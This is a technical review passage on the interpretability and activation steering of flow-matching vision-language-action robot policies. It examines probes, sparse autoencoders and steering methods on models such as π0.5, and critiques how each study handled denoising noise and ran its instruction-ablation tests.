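An experimenter can avoid choosing a layer or a denoising step by altering the camera image, because the change reaches every step through the conditioning. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, use this approach to measure which parts of an image affect an action. They blur a random selection of regions, run the policy and calculate the squared difference from the original action. After repeating this with many selections, they give each region the score

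score = average squared difference over all runs in which the region was blurred

They call this the Interventional Significance Score. Its formal definition uses Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The squared difference is proportional to this divergence if the policy's actions follow a Gaussian with a fixed spread, but flow-matching policies don't have to meet that condition. For example, blurring a region could change how often the robot passes a block on the left or right, and comparing two single actions would measure that change poorly.

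The published algorithm also doesn't specify that the blurred and original runs share their noise. If the noise differs, even two runs on the same image produce different actions. When the actions have a standard deviation of 0.1, noise alone produces an average squared difference of 0.02, while a blur that shifts the mean action by 0.1 adds only 0.01. Sharing the noise removes the difference due to noise alone, but the experimenter should still average over several noise samples, since a single sample may lie near a boundary between modes.

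A second source of background remains because each run blurs many regions at once. Suppose only one region matters, blurring it gives a squared difference of 1, and each run blurs half the image at random. The important region scores 1, but every irrelevant region scores 0.5 because the important one is also blurred in half of the runs that blur it. Subtracting each region's average squared difference over the runs that leave it visible would correct this, giving the important region a score of 1 and the others 0.

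Zhang and colleagues use the scores to calculate a Nuisance Mass Ratio, the share of the highest-scoring regions that lie in irrelevant parts of the scene. *Embodied Interpretability* reports that policies with a higher ratio did worse in new environments, which would make the ratio a useful warning sign before deployment. However, unshared noise raises the scores everywhere, and the background usually covers much of the image. A policy whose actions are more random could therefore get a higher ratio without relying more on the background.

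## Probes and sparse autoencoders on a network that runs many times

Activation patching changes a network's activations, whereas probing only reads them. A linear probe predicts some quantity, such as whether the gripper is closed, from an activation h:

prediction = w · h + b

The experimenter fits the weights w and the offset b on some rollouts and tests them on others. A common score is R², the share of the quantity's variance that the predictions explain. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always predicting the quantity's average.

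When π0.5 generates 50 commands in ten denoising steps, its 18-layer action expert produces 9,000 activation vectors per policy call, one for each combination of layer, chunk position and denoising step. These vectors all depend on the same observation and noise sample, so they are far from independent. If vectors from the same call appear in both the training and test data, the test score will be too high.

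The chunk position affects what the probe should predict. The activation at position 20 belongs to a command 20 control steps ahead, so the experimenter has to choose whether the probe predicts the gripper's state now or its state then. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) matches each position to the control step at which its command is due. If the robot executes only part of each chunk, the later positions belong to commands it never carries out.

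### One probe or ten

Fitting a separate probe at each denoising step shows when a quantity becomes linearly readable, but not whether the network represents it the same way at every step. The experimenter can test this by applying the probe from one step to the activations from another.

A single probe for all steps scores well only if one direction works at every step, so its score is useful to know before adding the same steering vector at every step. A low score is harder to interpret, because the steps may encode the same information in different directions. Suppose an activation equals g in the first five steps and -g in the last five, where g is +1 for a closed gripper and -1 for an open one, and both states are equally common. A shared probe would score 0, even though ten separate probes, one per step, would each score 1.

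Giving the shared probe the flow time as an extra input wouldn't help, because in a linear probe this only shifts the offset. The weights themselves have to depend on flow time:

prediction = (w₀ + tau · w₁) · h + b₀ + tau · b₁

This version lets the direction change gradually during a call and needs twice as many weights as a shared probe, while separate probes need ten times as many. The direction probably changes somewhat in π0.5, because the adaptive normalisation in every expert layer depends on flow time.

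### When the noisy chunk already contains the action

Late in a policy call, a probe can read the action from the expert's input. Suppose each observation allows only one action, and actions across the dataset have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With an ideal network, the noisy command is then exactly (1 - tau) · noise + tau · action, and a linear probe on this one number scores

R² = tau² / (tau² + (1 - tau)²)

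If all 50 commands in the chunk are the same, their noise partly averages out, so a probe on the whole noisy chunk does much better.

| Flow time tau | R² from one noisy command | R² from 50 equal commands |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.38 |
| 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The last of ten denoising steps starts at tau = 0.9, when the noisy chunk is already close to the final actions. A probe at that step could score 0.99 even if the expert had only copied its input, so a control probe on the raw noisy chunk at the same step is necessary. The control should receive every command in the chunk, because the expert's command tokens attend to one another and the activations at one token can contain information about the others.

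Comparing the two scores can still mislead. Suppose an activation equals the velocity, which here is the action minus the noise. Half of its variance is noise, so a probe on it scores 0.5 at every step, while a probe on the noisy chunk scores 0.99 at the last step. Yet the velocity and the noisy chunk together determine the action exactly. It is better to compare a probe on the noisy chunk alone with a probe on the chunk plus the activation. In this example, with one command, adding the activation raises R² by 1 at tau = 0 and by only 0.01 at tau = 0.9. The network's output is equally accurate at both steps, but it adds less at the later one because the noisy chunk alone already predicts the action almost perfectly.

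The first step needs the control too. In the earlier example with two scenes and two noise samples, the noise accounted for a tenth of the variance in the action, so a probe on pure noise would score 0.1. A probe for an object's position also needs the control, because the action depends on where the object is.

### Probing the backbone

The backbone runs only once per policy call, so a probe on it does not require choosing a denoising step and cannot recover the action from a noisy chunk. The backbone also never receives the noise sample, so in the two-scene example a probe for the action could explain at most the 90% of the variance that comes from the observation.

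A successful backbone probe may also read information that the policy never uses. Jin and colleagues point out that π0.5 discards the output of the backbone's final layer after storing the keys and values for the expert. Information that a probe finds in that output can no longer affect the action.

### What Grant and colleagues' probes found

In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang gave VLAs several kinds of prompt, including the correct instruction, an empty one and a negated one. They report that probes on late layers identified the kind of prompt with over 99% accuracy in every language-capable model. However, their results table lists this accuracy only for π0.5's backbone (99.3%). For OpenVLA-OFT and GR00T N1.5, it lists the accuracy of identifying the task instead (97.7% to 100%).

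Behaviour often didn't follow the prompt. When told not to do a task, π0.5 did it anyway in 29 of 30 episodes. The probe result is compatible with this, because a probe can tell a negated prompt from a normal one by its wording. The result shows that the activations carry information about the wording, but it doesn't show that the model represents what the instruction forbids.

Probes for individual action coordinates scored an R² of 0.97 to 0.98, and rollouts failed when Grant and colleagues removed the probe directions from the activations. They conclude that the network relies on the information in these directions. But they don't say which denoising step the activations came from, and at the last step a probe could score this high from the noisy command alone. The expert needs the noisy command to remove noise, so deleting a direction that carries it would probably break the policy whether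 or not that direction represents a planned movement.

The same uncertainty affects their comparison of π0.5's backbone and expert. Accuracy at identifying the goal rose from 56.4% at the backbone's first layer to 76.4% at layer 13, but stayed between about 62% and 66% in the expert. They take this as a sign that the backbone encodes the goal. The expert's accuracy could change with the denoising step, since a cleaner chunk contains more information about where the arm is going.

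Buurmeijer and colleagues used linear methods to recover action-related features accurately from π0.5, but found these features poorly separable in OpenVLA, which generates actions as discrete tokens.

### Averaging over the chunk

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't need a target chosen in advance, so researchers use it to look for features they haven't thought of. It rebuilds each activation from a few active features. Grant and colleagues trained SAEs with 64 active features in two ways. One encoded each chunk position separately. The other averaged the activations over all positions before encoding, then copied the result back to each position. They then ran the policies with the rebuilt activations in place of the originals. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over layers and LIBERO suites.

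| Model | No SAE | Each position encoded | Positions averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 expert | 89.9 | 81.3 | 3.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.4 | 80.1 | 7.3 |
| SmolVLA expert | 67.3 | 67.2 | 66.4 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 83.9 | 80.0 | 82.6 |
| X-VLA | 95.2 | 50.6 | 80.4 |

Averaging activations across positions made π0.5 fail in most episodes, even though the SAEs explained over 95% of the variance in the averages they were trained to reconstruct. That percentage doesn't measure the differences between positions that averaging removes. Keeping positions separate also worked better when the number of active features was changed to 32 or 128. Across those tests, π0.5 succeeded in 314 of 480 episodes with separate positions and 13 of 480 with averaged ones.

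Grant and colleagues explain the collapse by the loss of information about the phase of the movement, such as approaching or finishing. Denoising suggests another cause. If every position has the same activation in the last layer, the expert outputs the same velocity for every command. The commands start from different noise values, and moving them all by the same amount preserves those differences. When each observation allows one action, an ideal network would then produce

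command = average action + (its own noise - average noise)

In a 50-command chunk, the leftover noise has a standard deviation of 0.99, about as large as the normalised actions. Averaging at an earlier layer causes the same problem, because the noisy chunk enters π0.5's expert only at the input. Losing the differences between commands also matters, since OpenVLA-OFT has no sampling noise and collapsed too. One could separate the two causes by starting π0.5 from all-zero noise, which Lee and colleagues found it tolerates well. Averaging would then leave no noise, so any remaining failures would come from the lost differences between commands.

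The other three models may have appeared tolerant because of how the rebuilt activations were inserted into the network. In SmolVLA, the SAE replaced only the feed-forward outputs, as in the patching experiments, so the differences between positions survived in the residual stream. The paper is inconsistent about GR00T and X-VLA. It states that all the averaged results come from full replacement, but in separate single-layer tests, full replacement gave success rates of 2.0% for GR00T and 3.3% for X-VLA. Residual write-back gave 82.0% and 100% in the same tests.

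Residual write-back keeps the original activation and adds only the change caused by editing the code:

new activation = old activation + rebuilt(edited code) - rebuilt(original code)

If nobody edits the code, the last two terms cancel and the activation is unchanged. Any SAE, however poor, should then give high success, so high success isn't evidence that averaging preserved what the policy needs. OpenVLA-OFT also recovered, from 0% to 73.3%, but there is no such result for π0.5. The evidence that some architectures tolerate averaging is therefore weak.

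Layer depth creates a similar difficulty in the backbone. When positions were averaged, π0.5 failed almost completely with the SAE in backbone layers 0 to 13, but succeeded in 60% to 85% of episodes with it in layers 14 to 17. Grant and colleagues infer that late-layer activations vary little between positions. However, an edit after layer 16 can change only the keys and values of layer 17, and an edit after layer 17 changes nothing that the expert reads.

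### Removing single features

Residual write-back is more useful for removing one feature, because it preserves everything the SAE failed to capture. Grant and colleagues found that removing a single feature had no effect on success in 28% of cases for SmolVLA, 54% for π0.5, 59% for GR00T, 82% for X-VLA and 92% for OpenVLA-OFT. They suggest that several features represent each concept. But in most layers of the π0.5 expert, at least 40% of removals lowered success by 50 percentage points or more.

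Jin and colleagues tried to predict which features matter. They reduced each path of the robot's hand to a few keyframes, chosen so that straight lines between them stayed close to the path. Then they used the images, the robot's state and the progress through the task to group similar keyframes from different rollouts into events such as grasping or releasing. A feature scored highly if its activity spiked or switched on or off near these events. For comparison, they selected the features with the highest average activity over the whole task and some randomly chosen active features.

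In OpenVLA, removing an event-related feature lowered success by 19.2 points on average, compared with 4.5 points for removing one of the most active features. In π0.5's backbone, removing any single feature had little effect. The results were very different for π0.5's action expert, where success was 96.4% before any removal.

| Expert layer | Event-related | Most active | Random active |
|---|---|---|---|
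| 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 95.7 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 73.0 |
| 11 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 88.3 |
| 17 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 89.3 |

Features chosen only for their high activity were at least as destructive, so a feature's link to an event evidently doesn't explain these collapses. Jin and colleagues likewise interpret the expert results as a sign of broad sensitivity. When they partly suppressed features selected for one task, success fell by 24.0 points on that task and by 26.9 on a different one.

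Some of these features may be needed for denoising in every task. Each policy call runs all ten denoising steps, so a feature that tracks flow time or the remaining noise would look active throughout a rollout. Removing it could destabilise the arm in any task, and the arm did become unstable in one of the example failures. Jin and colleagues average each feature's activity over the activations matched to a control step, so their scores can't distinguish such a feature from one that represents movement. Plotting each feature's activity against the denoising step would help tell them apart.

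The SAE's directions were also only slightly more effective than principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most. In a separate test at expert layer 17, weakening an SAE feature reduced success from 99.0% to 77.0%. An edit of the same size along a principal component reduced it to 79.5%, and an edit along a random direction reduced it to 89.0%.

Milder edits sometimes changed a movement without making the task fail. When one feature from the random group in expert layer 5 was amplified by 50%, the robot lifted a bowl 6.1 cm higher on average and succeeded in all 30 trials. In a later test, editing an event-related feature increased the lift by only 0.9 cm, and did not increase it when the instruction was unrelated to the task.

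### Features that recur across tasks

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) asked how many features recur across episodes. They classified a feature as general if it switched on in short bursts in many episodes, and as memorised if it stayed active for long stretches in a few. In layer 5 of π0.5's backbone, 32 of 2,044 features were general after fine-tuning on LIBERO, compared with 104 of 2,046 after fine-tuning on the more varied DROID dataset.

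These counts don't show that the policy replays demonstrations. A feature that only represents the sight of a particular kitchen would also be active for long stretches in a few episodes. Swann and colleagues fitted a separate classifier for each dataset, so the difference between LIBERO and DROID may come partly from the classifiers. They trained each one on 30 hand-labelled features and excluded ambiguous features from the labelling.

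Researchers tested what the general features do by adding a feature's direction to the backbone's activations during rollouts. One feature was normally active when the hand was above an object, just before a grasp. Adding it made the robot hover over the object without picking it up. Another was normally active while the robot carried an object, and adding it sent the arm straight to the destination without the object. Each effect appeared in all three tasks tried, so these features plausibly play a general role.

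Grant and colleagues also say that Swann and colleagues changed which object a real π0.5 robot chose when the instruction was empty. But in the March 2026 version of their paper, Swann and colleagues say they ran their steering experiments on the LIBERO simulation benchmark, where the two features above changed the phase of the task. Changing the robot's choice is easier with an empty instruction than with one that names an object, because the feature doesn't have to override the instruction.

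### Which denoising steps the studies used

| Study | Expert activations used for training | Denoising steps edited |
|---|---|---|
| Grant and colleagues | Step not stated | Not stated |
| Jin and colleagues | Denoising passes, one SAE per layer | During denoising, with no particular step selected |
| Swann and colleagues | Step not stated | Every step |

Grant and colleagues describe their training data as about 10,000 forward passes with 50 positions each. If a forward pass means a whole policy call, they kept only one vector per position from the ten denoising steps. An SAE trained on one step and used at all ten would have to reconstruct activations unlike those it was trained on. This might be one reason their SAEs lowered π0.5's success rate by almost nine points, while Jin and colleagues measured 95.8% to 97.2% success with reconstructed expert activations, about the same as without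 an SAE. The two studies also used different SAE sizes and training settings.

The missing information matters less for the features that Swann and colleagues steered on LIBERO, because those features are in the backbone, where an edit reaches every denoising step. Their SAEs for the expert are harder to interpret. Their project page describes the control step, which spans many tokens, as the natural unit for robot data, and the paper's measures of generality are not indexed by denoising step. *Beyond Task Success* (2026), which uses these measures to compare VLAs with world-action models, also indexes features only by episode and control step. A feature active in only one of the ten denoising steps could therefore receive the same description as one active in all ten.

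## Steering a flow-matching policy through its activations

Sparse autoencoders are one source of directions for editing a policy's activations. An older method, which takes its directions from the model's vocabulary, began with policies that do no denoising. Häon and colleagues started from the feed-forward block of each transformer layer, whose output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors, one per neuron:

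output = a₁ · w₁ + a₂ · w₂ + …

A neuron's vector w, unlike its activation a, is the same for every input. Multiplying w by the matrix that turns activations into words gives a score for every word, and the highest-scoring words serve as the neuron's label. Häon and colleagues chose clusters of neurons with labels such as "slow" or "up" and clamped each cluster, replacing its activations with one fixed number throughout a rollout.

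The experiments on OpenVLA used ten long LIBERO tasks, with ten rollouts per task and setting. On average, steering with the "fast" clusters moved the hand 27.7% further than steering with the "slow" ones. Standardised effect sizes ranged from -0.09 to 1.42, so the effect was slightly reversed in at least one setting. "Up" clusters from the late layers worked nearly as well as clusters from all layers, while those from the early layers had almost no effect.

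Häon and colleagues ran their real-robot tests on π0-FAST, which outputs actions as tokens and has no flow-matching expert, although the abstract gives the model as π0. They fine-tuned it on demonstrations at three heights and three speeds, without mentioning height or speed in the instructions. They then clamped six neurons, with ten rollouts per condition. Clamping the "low" and "slow" clusters lowered and slowed the predicted motion more than changing the instruction did, while clamping random neurons had little effect. The "high" and "fast" clusters produced about the same motion as no edit. The robot never actually moved slower in the speed test, because it always executed the unedited commands while the software recorded what each edited model would have done.

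These results alone don't show that backbone neurons can steer a flow-matching expert. In OpenVLA and π0-FAST, a clamped neuron adds directly to the activations that become action tokens, but in π0 it can affect the action only through the stored keys and values. Khayatan, Meziane and colleagues (2026) state in *DiMaS* that neuron clamping applies only to models that generate tokens. But Buurmeijer and colleagues applied it to π0.5 as a baseline for their own method, and it sometimes worked.

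### One edit that every denoising step reads

Buurmeijer and colleagues' own method combines a probe with the smallest push that changes its reading. The linear probe, which they call an observer, has weights w and predicts a feature of the behaviour from the average activation of the backbone's tokens. If the prediction is above the allowed range, the controller adds the same vector to every token:

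push = (upper limit - prediction) · w / ‖w‖²

A corresponding rule applies to predictions that are too low, and predictions within the range need no edit. The edit places the observer's prediction exactly on the limit by construction, so only a rollout can show whether the robot stays within the range.

The table compares this controller with other ways of changing π0.5's behaviour. Its values are percentages of rollouts. The wine-bottle test used 100 simulated rollouts per method, and the other tests used 50 on a real robot.

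| Preferred behaviour | No edit | Changed instruction | Clamped neurons | Observer and push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a wine bottle by its base | 28 | 40 | 3 | 73 |
| Grasp a mug by its handle | 14 | 46 | 38 | 74 |
| Choose a banana over a fork | 52 | 40 | 64 | 100 |
| Choose a glass bowl over a plastic one | 48 | 62 | 94 | 100 |

Clamping neurons can therefore steer a flow-matching policy, but not reliably in the intended direction. The observer-based push worked in all four tests, and the real robot still picked up the object it chose every time. Buurmeijer and colleagues did not test whether the robot then completed the blender or oven task. They fitted the observers on the unedited rollouts, which for the mug included only seven handle grasps, so the results provide little evidence about other objects.

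Other experiments required the simulated robot to lift objects either at most 10 cm or at least 20 cm. When the policy generated 100 action chunks from different noise and the robot used the one that best complied, fewer than 10% of rollouts satisfied each requirement. Pushing the activations worked much more often, with little loss of task success, which suggests that the push shifts the range of actions the policy produces. Clipping the commands also worked well, so enforcing a limit of this kind doesn't require access to activations.

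Li (2025), in *VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions*, edited activations in π0's backbone only at the text positions. He averaged the activations at those positions over 20 demonstrations of a task, separately for each layer, and called the result a text latent. With a blank instruction, π0 succeeded in 16% to 28% of attempts on three LIBERO suites. Adding the task's text latent raised this to between 81% and 94%.

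To combine the start of one task with the end of another, Li blended their text latents. His formula simplifies to

new h = h + (1 - 2α) · (T₁ - T₂)

As α rises from 0 to 1 over the rollout, the edit first favours task 1, disappears halfway, and then favours task 2. On 20 new combinations of familiar movements, success rose from 9% to 83%. Switching the written instruction halfway, without editing the activations, reached 69%, so most of the gain came from giving the policy one part of the task at a time. With a blank instruction, blending reached only 25%.

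The steered policy had learned locations more than objects. In one task, the text latent for moving a wine bottle made π0 pick up a carton of orange juice that stood where the bottle used to be.

Both methods edit the backbone, so all ten denoising steps use the edited output. In the earlier example, such an edit changed the final action from 0.6 to 0.4. This edit changes the velocity by -0.2 / (1 - tau), which is -0.2 at the first step and -2 at the last. The expert itself increases the correction as the remaining time, 1 - tau, shrinks.

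### Why ten equal pushes don't add up

An edit inside the expert that adds the same amount to the velocity at every step has no such automatic correction. Adding δ to the velocity at each of ten Euler steps of size 0.1 should move the action by δ in total. But later steps can remove most of an earlier displacement, as they did after single edits.

The table shows how far the action moves in three of the earlier examples. In the "varied" column, the demonstrated actions have a standard deviation of 0.1. In the last column, half of the demonstrated actions are -1 and half are +1. The sample there starts from a noise value of -0.3, so without a push it ends at -1.

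| Push at every step | One demonstrated action | Varied demonstrations | Two actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 2.04 |
| 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 2.08 |

With one demonstrated action, only the push applied at the last step remains in the final action. With varied demonstrations, about a quarter of the total push remains, and more than two thirds of that comes from the last three steps. With two demonstrated actions, increasing the push from 0.3 to 0.4 moves the sample to the other mode, but doubling it from there has almost no further effect.

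Gökmen, Topcu and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies by Steering Them*, give a rule for small pushes that is the continuous form of the earlier product of Jacobians:

change in chunk = ∫ Ψ(tau) · Δv(tau) dtau

Here Δv is the change in velocity, and Ψ(tau) stands for the product of all the later Jacobians.

Adding a constant vector to the expert's activations doesn't produce a constant change in velocity (Δv). Normalisation divides by the size of the activation, so each further increase in the vector's size has less effect. In π0.5, normalisation also depends on flow time, so the same vector can change the velocity differently at each step. Researchers therefore have to calibrate the strength of an edit on finished chunks or rollouts.

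### Filtering and replacing the expert's activations

Two methods learn their edits from recorded activations of the expert. COAST, by Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, filters one layer at every denoising step, using either one filter throughout or a separate one for each step. It needs 15 practice rollouts per task, divided into successes and failures. For each group, Miao and colleagues compute the covariance R of the activations and turn it into a filter called a conceptor:

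C = R · (R + I / a²)⁻¹

The setting a controls how selective the filter is. Along a direction where the activations have variance λ, the filter keeps a fraction λ / (λ + 1/a²) of the activation, so it leaves high-variance directions almost unchanged.

A combined filter then keeps directions that pass the success filter but not the failure filter. If those filters keep 0.9 and 0.1 of a direction, the combined filter keeps 0.82 of it. If both keep 0.9, it keeps only 0.10. The edit mixes the filtered activation with the original:

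new h = (1 - β) · h + β · C · h

On LIBERO-10, using one filter for all steps raised π0.5's success rate from 43% to 76%, and using separate filters raised it to 80%. Adding the average difference between success and failure raised it by 4 points and an SAE-based edit by 17, while fine-tuning on the same 15 rollouts lowered it by 3. The advantage of separate filters could be due to chance, and it disappeared in RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchens, where both versions reached 55%.

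Miao and colleagues used an early checkpoint of π0.5 for LIBERO because the fully trained model rarely fails there. The edit may therefore have provided some of the improvement that further training would have. But the method also helped fully trained models in RoboCasa, raising the success rate of GR00T N1.5 from 59% to 75% and that of Diffusion Policy from 32% to 46%.

Gökmen and colleagues reimplemented COAST and found almost no benefit for finished π0.5 models. The success rate on 62 difficult LIBERO tasks rose from 5.3% to 6.5%, and on 120 simulated tabletop tasks it stayed at 26.4%. When a policy almost never succeeds, there are few successes to learn a filter from, so the method may suit policies that already succeed some of the time.

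Miao and colleagues attribute the gains to a shift toward the activations of successful rollouts. The formula doesn't guarantee this, because each covariance describes how a group varies around its own average, not where that average lies. The combined filter also keeps only about 1% of the dimensions in π0.5, so the edit shrinks most of the activation, multiplying it by 1 - β. The next layer's normalisation largely cancels a uniform shrinkage, but later layers' contributions then make up a larger share of the residual stream. Multiplying the whole activation by 1 - β, without a filter, would show how much of the gain comes from shrinkage. The additive edits and the fine-tuning don't test this.

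DiMaS edits the second-to-last layer of the expert and learns a separate map for each of the ten denoising steps. To make a robot slower, Khayatan and colleagues collect activations from the fastest and slowest quarters of its recorded actions. An optimal-transport algorithm matches the two sets so that the total squared distance between matched activations is as small as possible. During a rollout, a classifier checks whether the current activation looks fast. If it does, the method finds the nearest recorded fast activation, looks up its slow counterpart, and moves toward it:

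new h = (1 - α) · h + α · (matched slow activation)

With α = 0.5, this could either speed up or slow down both π0.5 and SmolVLA. On LIBERO-10, slowing π0.5 reduced its success from 96% to 90%. Changing the amount of vertical movement reduced success more, because a robot that stays too low can't lift an object into a basket. Increasing speed or vertical movement was less reliable than reducing it. Khayatan and colleagues attribute this to successful motions slowing down and descending before a grasp. Edits meant to slow π0.5 worked in layers 15 to 17, but the same procedure in layers 3 to 9 made it faster.

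Larger values of α reduced success further, and mismatched noise may be one reason. At α = 1, the edit inserts an activation recorded with different noise. In the patching experiments, this kind of mismatch left noise in the finished action chunk.

Khayatan and colleagues conclude that speed is "linearly decodable but not linearly steerable". In SmolVLA's expert, a linear classifier separated fast and slow activations almost perfectly at the later denoising steps, yet adding a fixed direction changed speed unreliably. We would expect such high accuracy late in a call if the classifier read the action from the noisy chunk. More importantly, they tested steering with the average difference between fast and slow activations only in the backbone. In the expert, their linear baseline was the smallest push that made a probe give the desired output, and this may not be the push that best changes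 the action. Adding the average difference at the layer and steps that DiMaS uses would be a fairer test of whether linear steering fails.

### Pushing the hand toward a target

Contrastive Direction Steering, the method of Gökmen and colleagues, adds vectors to the command tokens at the expert's input. Each vector has a separate value for every command in the chunk, and the same vectors apply at all ten denoising steps:

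new h = h + α₁ · b₁ + α₂ · b₂ + …

Training finds 64 such vectors without labels or rewards. It favours vectors that each change the predicted velocity consistently across scenes and noise samples, but differently from the other vectors. Gökmen and colleagues then measure how far each vector moves the robot's hand. At each policy call, a person, a vision-language model or the simulator supplies a target position, and the method computes the strengths α from it.

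The simpler way to set them, called lookup, picks the vector whose measured movement m best matches the required movement d and sets

α = d · m / ‖m‖²

The lookup method assumes that movement is proportional to strength. The gradient method instead adjusts all the strengths with two gradient steps computed through the full denoising process, and keeps the edit only if it brings the predicted position closer to the target. On the 62 difficult LIBERO tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 5.3% of attempts without steering, 17.4% with lookup and 20.6% with the gradient method. Random vectors of the same size succeeded in 4.9% of attempts with the gradient method. They moved the hand by a median of 2.8 mm, compared with 28 mm for the learned vectors.

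Much of this gain comes from knowing the target. A simple controller that moved the hand straight toward the target and handed control to π0.5 within 8 cm of it reached 16.7%. But on LIBERO-PRO, which alters familiar tasks in four ways, that controller averaged 36.6%, below the unedited policy's 58.9%. The gradient method averaged 63.8%, so it kept more of what the policy had learned about approaching objects. The table gives π0.5's success rates in percent for each kind of alteration.

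| Alteration | No edit | Lookup | Gradient method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions | 26.6 | 37.4 | 45.6 |
| Goal | 26.0 | 45.9 | 52.1 |
| Appearance | 86.5 | 71.9 | 73.2 |
| Wording | 96.4 | 79.9 | 84.1 |

Steering helped when the robot had to go somewhere new, but even a correct target made it fail more often when the familiar motion still worked. With π0, lookup reduced the average success rate from 48.3% to 27.9%, while the gradient method left it almost unchanged at 47.7%. The false assumption of proportionality may contribute to that gap, although the gradient method also benefits from combining several vectors and rejecting edits that don't help.

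On a real robot, π0.5 fully succeeded in 28% of 47 trials without steering and in 67% of 45 trials with it. The person who scored the trials knew which method was running.

Gökmen and colleagues argue that steering during denoising is more efficient than choosing the initial noise. In a closed-loop comparison, a 100-step search for better noise reached 15.6% success and took 9.8 seconds per policy call, while two gradient steps on the vector strengths reached 19.9% in half a second. They also estimate that a unit change in the noise moves each number in π0.5's chunk by only about 0.001. This estimate is a geometric mean over 320 numbers, but 250 of them are padding that a well-trained policy sets to the same value regardless of the noise, so it is a poor measure of how the noise affects the 70 numbers that control the robot.

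They also conclude that steering only selects among motions the policy already has. They prove that a chunk with zero probability before steering still has zero probability afterwards. But a nonzero probability is weak evidence of skill, for the same reason as with choosing the noise. In their test on π0.5, steering typically changed a chunk's probability density by a factor of about e¹⁶⁷⁵, though the padding may inflate this figure. The successful rollouts are better evidence of existing skill, because the vectors only guide the hand's position and the frozen policy still has to grasp and release the object.

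## Whether the instruction causes the action

The ordinary way to steer a VLA is to change its instruction. To test whether the instruction causes an action, an experimenter runs the policy twice on the same observation and the same initial noise, with two different instructions. With a deterministic sampler nothing else differs between the calls, so any difference between the finished action chunks comes from the instruction:

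effect = F(observation, instruction B, ε) - F(observation, instruction A, ε)

Noise alone also changes the chunk, so the experimenter runs instruction A with many noise samples, measures how far apart the chunks are, and compares the instruction's effect with that spread. This comparison effectively adds the instruction as a third input to the crossed noise design.

*LA4VLA* (2026) reverses the test by keeping the instruction fixed and removing or swapping the image. This works for short commands that specify a direction, such as moving an object to the left, because the correct motion is known whatever the camera shows.

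### Encoded, computed with, acted on, obeyed

Four findings can all sound like "the policy uses language":

- A probe can read the instruction from the activations.
- Changing the instruction changes the velocity at some denoising step.
- Changing it changes the finished chunk.
- Changing it changes which task the robot does.

Evidence of the instruction at one stage of the policy doesn't guarantee that it affects the next stage. The backbone's text positions start as the words of the instruction, so a probe will find those words there even if the action expert doesn't use them. Wulff and Cangelosi's layer effects were measured on a single predicted velocity, and later steps can erase a change in one velocity. Even if the final action chunk changes, it can still take the hand to the same object.

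In the single-number policy, suppose an action near 0.6 reaches an object on the right and an action near -0.6 reaches an object on the left. Demonstrated actions vary around these values with a standard deviation of 0.1. The table shows how three policies, starting from a noise value of 0.5, respond when the instruction changes from the right object to the left one. The last two columns show averages over many noise samples.

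| Policy | Right requested | Left requested | Squared difference, same noise | Squared difference, separate noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the instruction | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Shifts slightly | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Follows the instruction | 0.65 | -0.55 | 1.44 | 1.46 |

In the second policy, the instruction affects the actions half as much as noise alone does, and the robot still reaches for the wrong object. If each call used separate noise, a single pair of calls would show a shift in the wrong direction about a quarter of the time.

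If the policy has several modes in a scene, counting how many samples reach each object under each instruction is more useful than measuring distances. Without an instruction, some noise samples may lead to the left object and others to the right one. Asking for the left object then changes only the samples that would have gone right.

The test covers a single policy call because the observations soon diverge in a rollout. But only rollouts can show which task the robot performs, and most of the published evidence comes from them.

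### Taking the instruction away

In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang replaced the instruction with an empty one. The table gives success rates in percent on two LIBERO suites.

| Model | Goal, correct | Goal, empty | Object, correct | Object, empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 92.6 | 5.8 | 91.0 | 31.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 98.0 | 12.0 | 100.0 | 96.0 |
| X-VLA | 94.0 | 10.0 | 100.0 | 60.0 |
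| GR00T N1.5 | 97.0 | 0.0 | 93.0 | 70.0 |
| SmolVLA | | | 89.2 | 0.0 |

All ten tasks in the Goal suite share one scene, so a policy that picked a task at random would succeed about one time in ten. Without an instruction, none of the models does much better than that. In the Object suite, each task has its own scene, in which the demonstrators always picked up the same object. A network can fit such data equally well with or without using the text, so training does not require the policy to connect the object's name with the object it picks up.

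In *LangForce* (2026), a model trained without instructions succeeded in 44.6% of attempts on 24 simulated kitchen tasks, compared with 47.8% for a model trained with them. Because the scene alone can indicate the task, a high score in scenes like these doesn't show what the policy would do if given a different instruction.

An empty instruction is also an unfamiliar input, and it can make a policy fail even when the policy doesn't need the missing information. With an empty instruction, SmolVLA failed all 500 attempts on the Object suite, although the images still revealed the task. It also failed all 12 attempts with an empty, one-token or irrelevant prompt, but succeeded in 11 of 12 with the true instruction. Part of π0.5's drop on Object may have the same cause.

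The size of that drop varies between studies. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, also removed the instruction from π0.5 and measured 56.6% success on Object, where Grant and colleagues measured 31.6%. On Goal they measured 10.2%, again about the rate of random choice. Grant and colleagues ran π0.5 on each suite 500 times but used one fixed starting state per task, so their results cover only ten layouts per suite.

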